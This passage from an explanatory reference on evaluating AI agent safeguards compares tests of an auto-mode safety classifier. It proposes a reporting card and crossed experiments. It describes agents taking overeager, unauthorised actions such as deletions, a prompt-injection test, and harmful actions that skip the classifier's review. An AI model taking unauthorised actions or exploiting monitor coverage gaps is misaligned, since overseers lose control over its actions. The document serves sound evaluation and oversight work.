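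### A short reporting card

The card below combines these rules with the causes of divergence described so far. It is this reference's own synthesis, not an existing standard. The three columns apply it to Anthropic's March test of overeager actions, Ji and colleagues' April test, and Trajectory Labs' July test of prompt injection. "Missing" marks information that is not in the published accounts.

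| Item | Anthropic (17% missed) | Ji and colleagues (81.0% missed) | Trajectory Labs (0 of 720 succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and active layers | Launch classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | Auto mode in April, with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent | Claude Code 2.1.205 in auto mode with three models; no official browser extension |
| Share of harmful actions reviewed | **Missing** | 64% (91 of 142) | **Missing** |
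| Source of cases | 52 incidents that people noticed | 128 requests written to be ambiguous | 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen |
| Threat model and attacker budget | Overeager agent; no attacker | Overeager agent; no attacker | Outsider who plants instructions; ten tries per scenario; effort spent on developing attacks **missing** |
| Attacks adapted to the product? | Not applicable | Not applicable | Adapted to an earlier model, not to those tested |
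| Failure criterion and judge | An employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | Fixed rule on permitted items; model as judge; a person agreed on 44 of 50 | Attack reached its goal; judge **missing** |
| Unit and repeats | Action; number of runs **missing** | Action; one run per request | Attempt; ten per scenario |
| 95% interval | **Missing** (about 8% to 30%) | 73.8% to 87.4% | **Missing** (upper limit 0.4% to 4.1%) |
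| False positives on the same workload | **Missing** | 19.8% | **Missing** |
| Result without the safeguard | 100% by design, since every case was a harmful action | Safe completion of tasks only: 29.7% without, 32.8% with | 0.09% succeeded |
| Funding and redaction rights | Anthropic tested its own product | No funder named | Anthropic paid; redaction rights **missing** |

The figures in brackets are calculations from the published counts. Readers who know the sample size and how the cases were grouped can calculate a missing interval themselves, but they cannot fill in most of the other blanks.

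The most important missing figures for comparing the 17% with the 81.0% are Anthropic's share of actions reviewed and its false positive rate. The first would show how many of the 52 actions would have bypassed the classifier in the real product. The second would show whether the classifier that caught 83% of the dangerous actions also blocked much of the legitimate work around them. Anthropic could publish the first as a single count, without describing any of the incidents. The second would take more work because it requires collecting harmless actions from similar sessions.

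Ji and colleagues have the most complete column, but this doesn't make 81.0% a better estimate of the miss rate in everyday work. A complete card shows what a number measures, which may still not be what the reader needs.

### Running each side's cases on the same product

Two completed cards may show that the tests differed in several ways without showing how much each difference mattered. A crossed test could measure this. It would run Anthropic's cases and Ji and colleagues' cases on both the classifier alone and the whole product, with the version and the judge held constant. The existing results fill only two of the four cells:

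| | Classifier alone | Whole product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 52 overeager actions | 17% missed | Unknown |
| Ji and colleagues' 142 unsafe actions | Unknown, but between 45.1% and 81.0% | 81.0% missed |

The miss rate in the lower-left cell would be between 45.1% and 81.0%. The classifier reviewed 91 of the 142 actions and missed 64. If it had also reviewed the other 51, it would have missed 64 of 142 if it caught them all, and 115 of 142 if it caught none. Even the lower rate is 28 points worse than the 17% on Anthropic's actions, so coverage could explain at most 36 points of the 64-point gap. These figures treat the 17% as the classifier's own miss rate and ignore chance, and the 28 points could include differences in how the two teams defined a dangerous action.

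The full experiment would replace these limits with measurements. Each comparison changes one thing:

| What changes | What stays the same | Cause isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone or whole product | Cases, version, judge | Unreviewed actions and other layers |
| Anthropic's cases or Ji and colleagues' | Part tested, version, judge | Mix and difficulty of the cases |
| One team's judge or the other's | Recorded actions and decisions | Definition of failure and judging errors |
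| March version or current version | Cases, part tested, judge | Changes to the product |
| First run or repeat run | Everything | Inconsistency in the system |

The effect of coverage may differ between the two sets of cases, so the testers should report it for each.

The whole-product tests should take two forms. In a replay, testers send recorded actions through the product's normal routes, so the agent cannot change its behaviour between tests. This shows which actions reach the classifier and how it classifies them. In a live run, the agent starts from the user's request and chooses its own actions. It may avoid the dangerous step or retry it after a block. Comparing the results of the two forms shows how the agent's behaviour affects the outcome.

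The teams should also exchange harmless cases. Otherwise, the experiment would explain the gap in miss rates but not why one false positive rate was 0.4% and the other 19.8%.

For prompt injection, the teams would need to exchange attackers as well as recorded attacks, because an attack adapted to one product may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the strength of its safeguards. Each group of attackers would attack the same version for the same number of hours, with the same information about its defences. Attacking a version with the safeguard switched off would show how many attacks the model resists without it.

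Access is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since Ji and colleagues' entire test cost $16.09. Outsiders generally cannot send actions straight to auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic's 52 incidents come from its employees' sessions, which may contain confidential work. If Anthropic agreed, a government institute or an independent evaluator could hold both sets, run all four combinations and publish only the totals. Anthropic could also run Ji and colleagues' requests on the classifier alone, which would fill the lower-left cell without exposing any of its own data.

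### The costs of standardising

Shared test cases become less useful once developers can train on them. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private and regularly checks whether models do better on the ones it has shared. It also adds canary strings, distinctive text that helps it find leaked tasks. But readers cannot check whether private cases are really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues could question nine of the ten prompts about political activity only because the original researchers had published them. Publishing a random sample and keeping the rest private would allow some checking while preserving most of the test.

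Detailed reports can also help attackers, who could target the actions that a report says skip review or use a working jailbreak it includes. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for maximum transparency about a test's aims and methods while withholding dangerous data and jailbreak details.

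Most of the card, including the number of cases, the interval, the judge's accuracy and the source of funding, is of little use to an attacker. A developer that cites security as a reason to withhold a false positive rate should have to explain how publishing it would help an attacker.

A harder objection is that a required metric can become a target. If regulators judged products by the classifier's miss rate, a developer could lower that rate by blocking more actions, including harmless ones, or by routing the most difficult actions around the classifier so they weren't counted. Readers could detect both from the card's entries on false positives and coverage. But a developer could still tune its product to a shared benchmark and neglect harms that the benchmark omits. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning.

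Standards can also distort what testers choose to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring favours whatever a machine can score easily. It is easy to check whether an agent deleted a file, but much harder to check whether the user had authorised the deletion. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined in March concerned authorisation. A shared benchmark would also be unsuitable for very rare harms. Kaur audited eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

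These objections are stronger against a fixed test or a pass mark than against disclosure. A team that records on a card how it tested a product can still choose a better method next year, as long as it states what changed.

Disclosure still takes work, and small teams may resent another form. Reuel and colleagues note that developers and researchers have not widely adopted earlier reporting documents that had to be completed by hand. Their own system extracts what it can from existing publications and accepts partial records, but it cannot recover unpublished information, such as how many of Anthropic's 52 actions would have skipped review. According to the UK AI Security Institute, evaluators have also not settled how flexible a template should be, because the tests vary so much. For example, an "attacker budget" entry is essential when testing for prompt injection but has no meaning when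 testing for honest mistakes.
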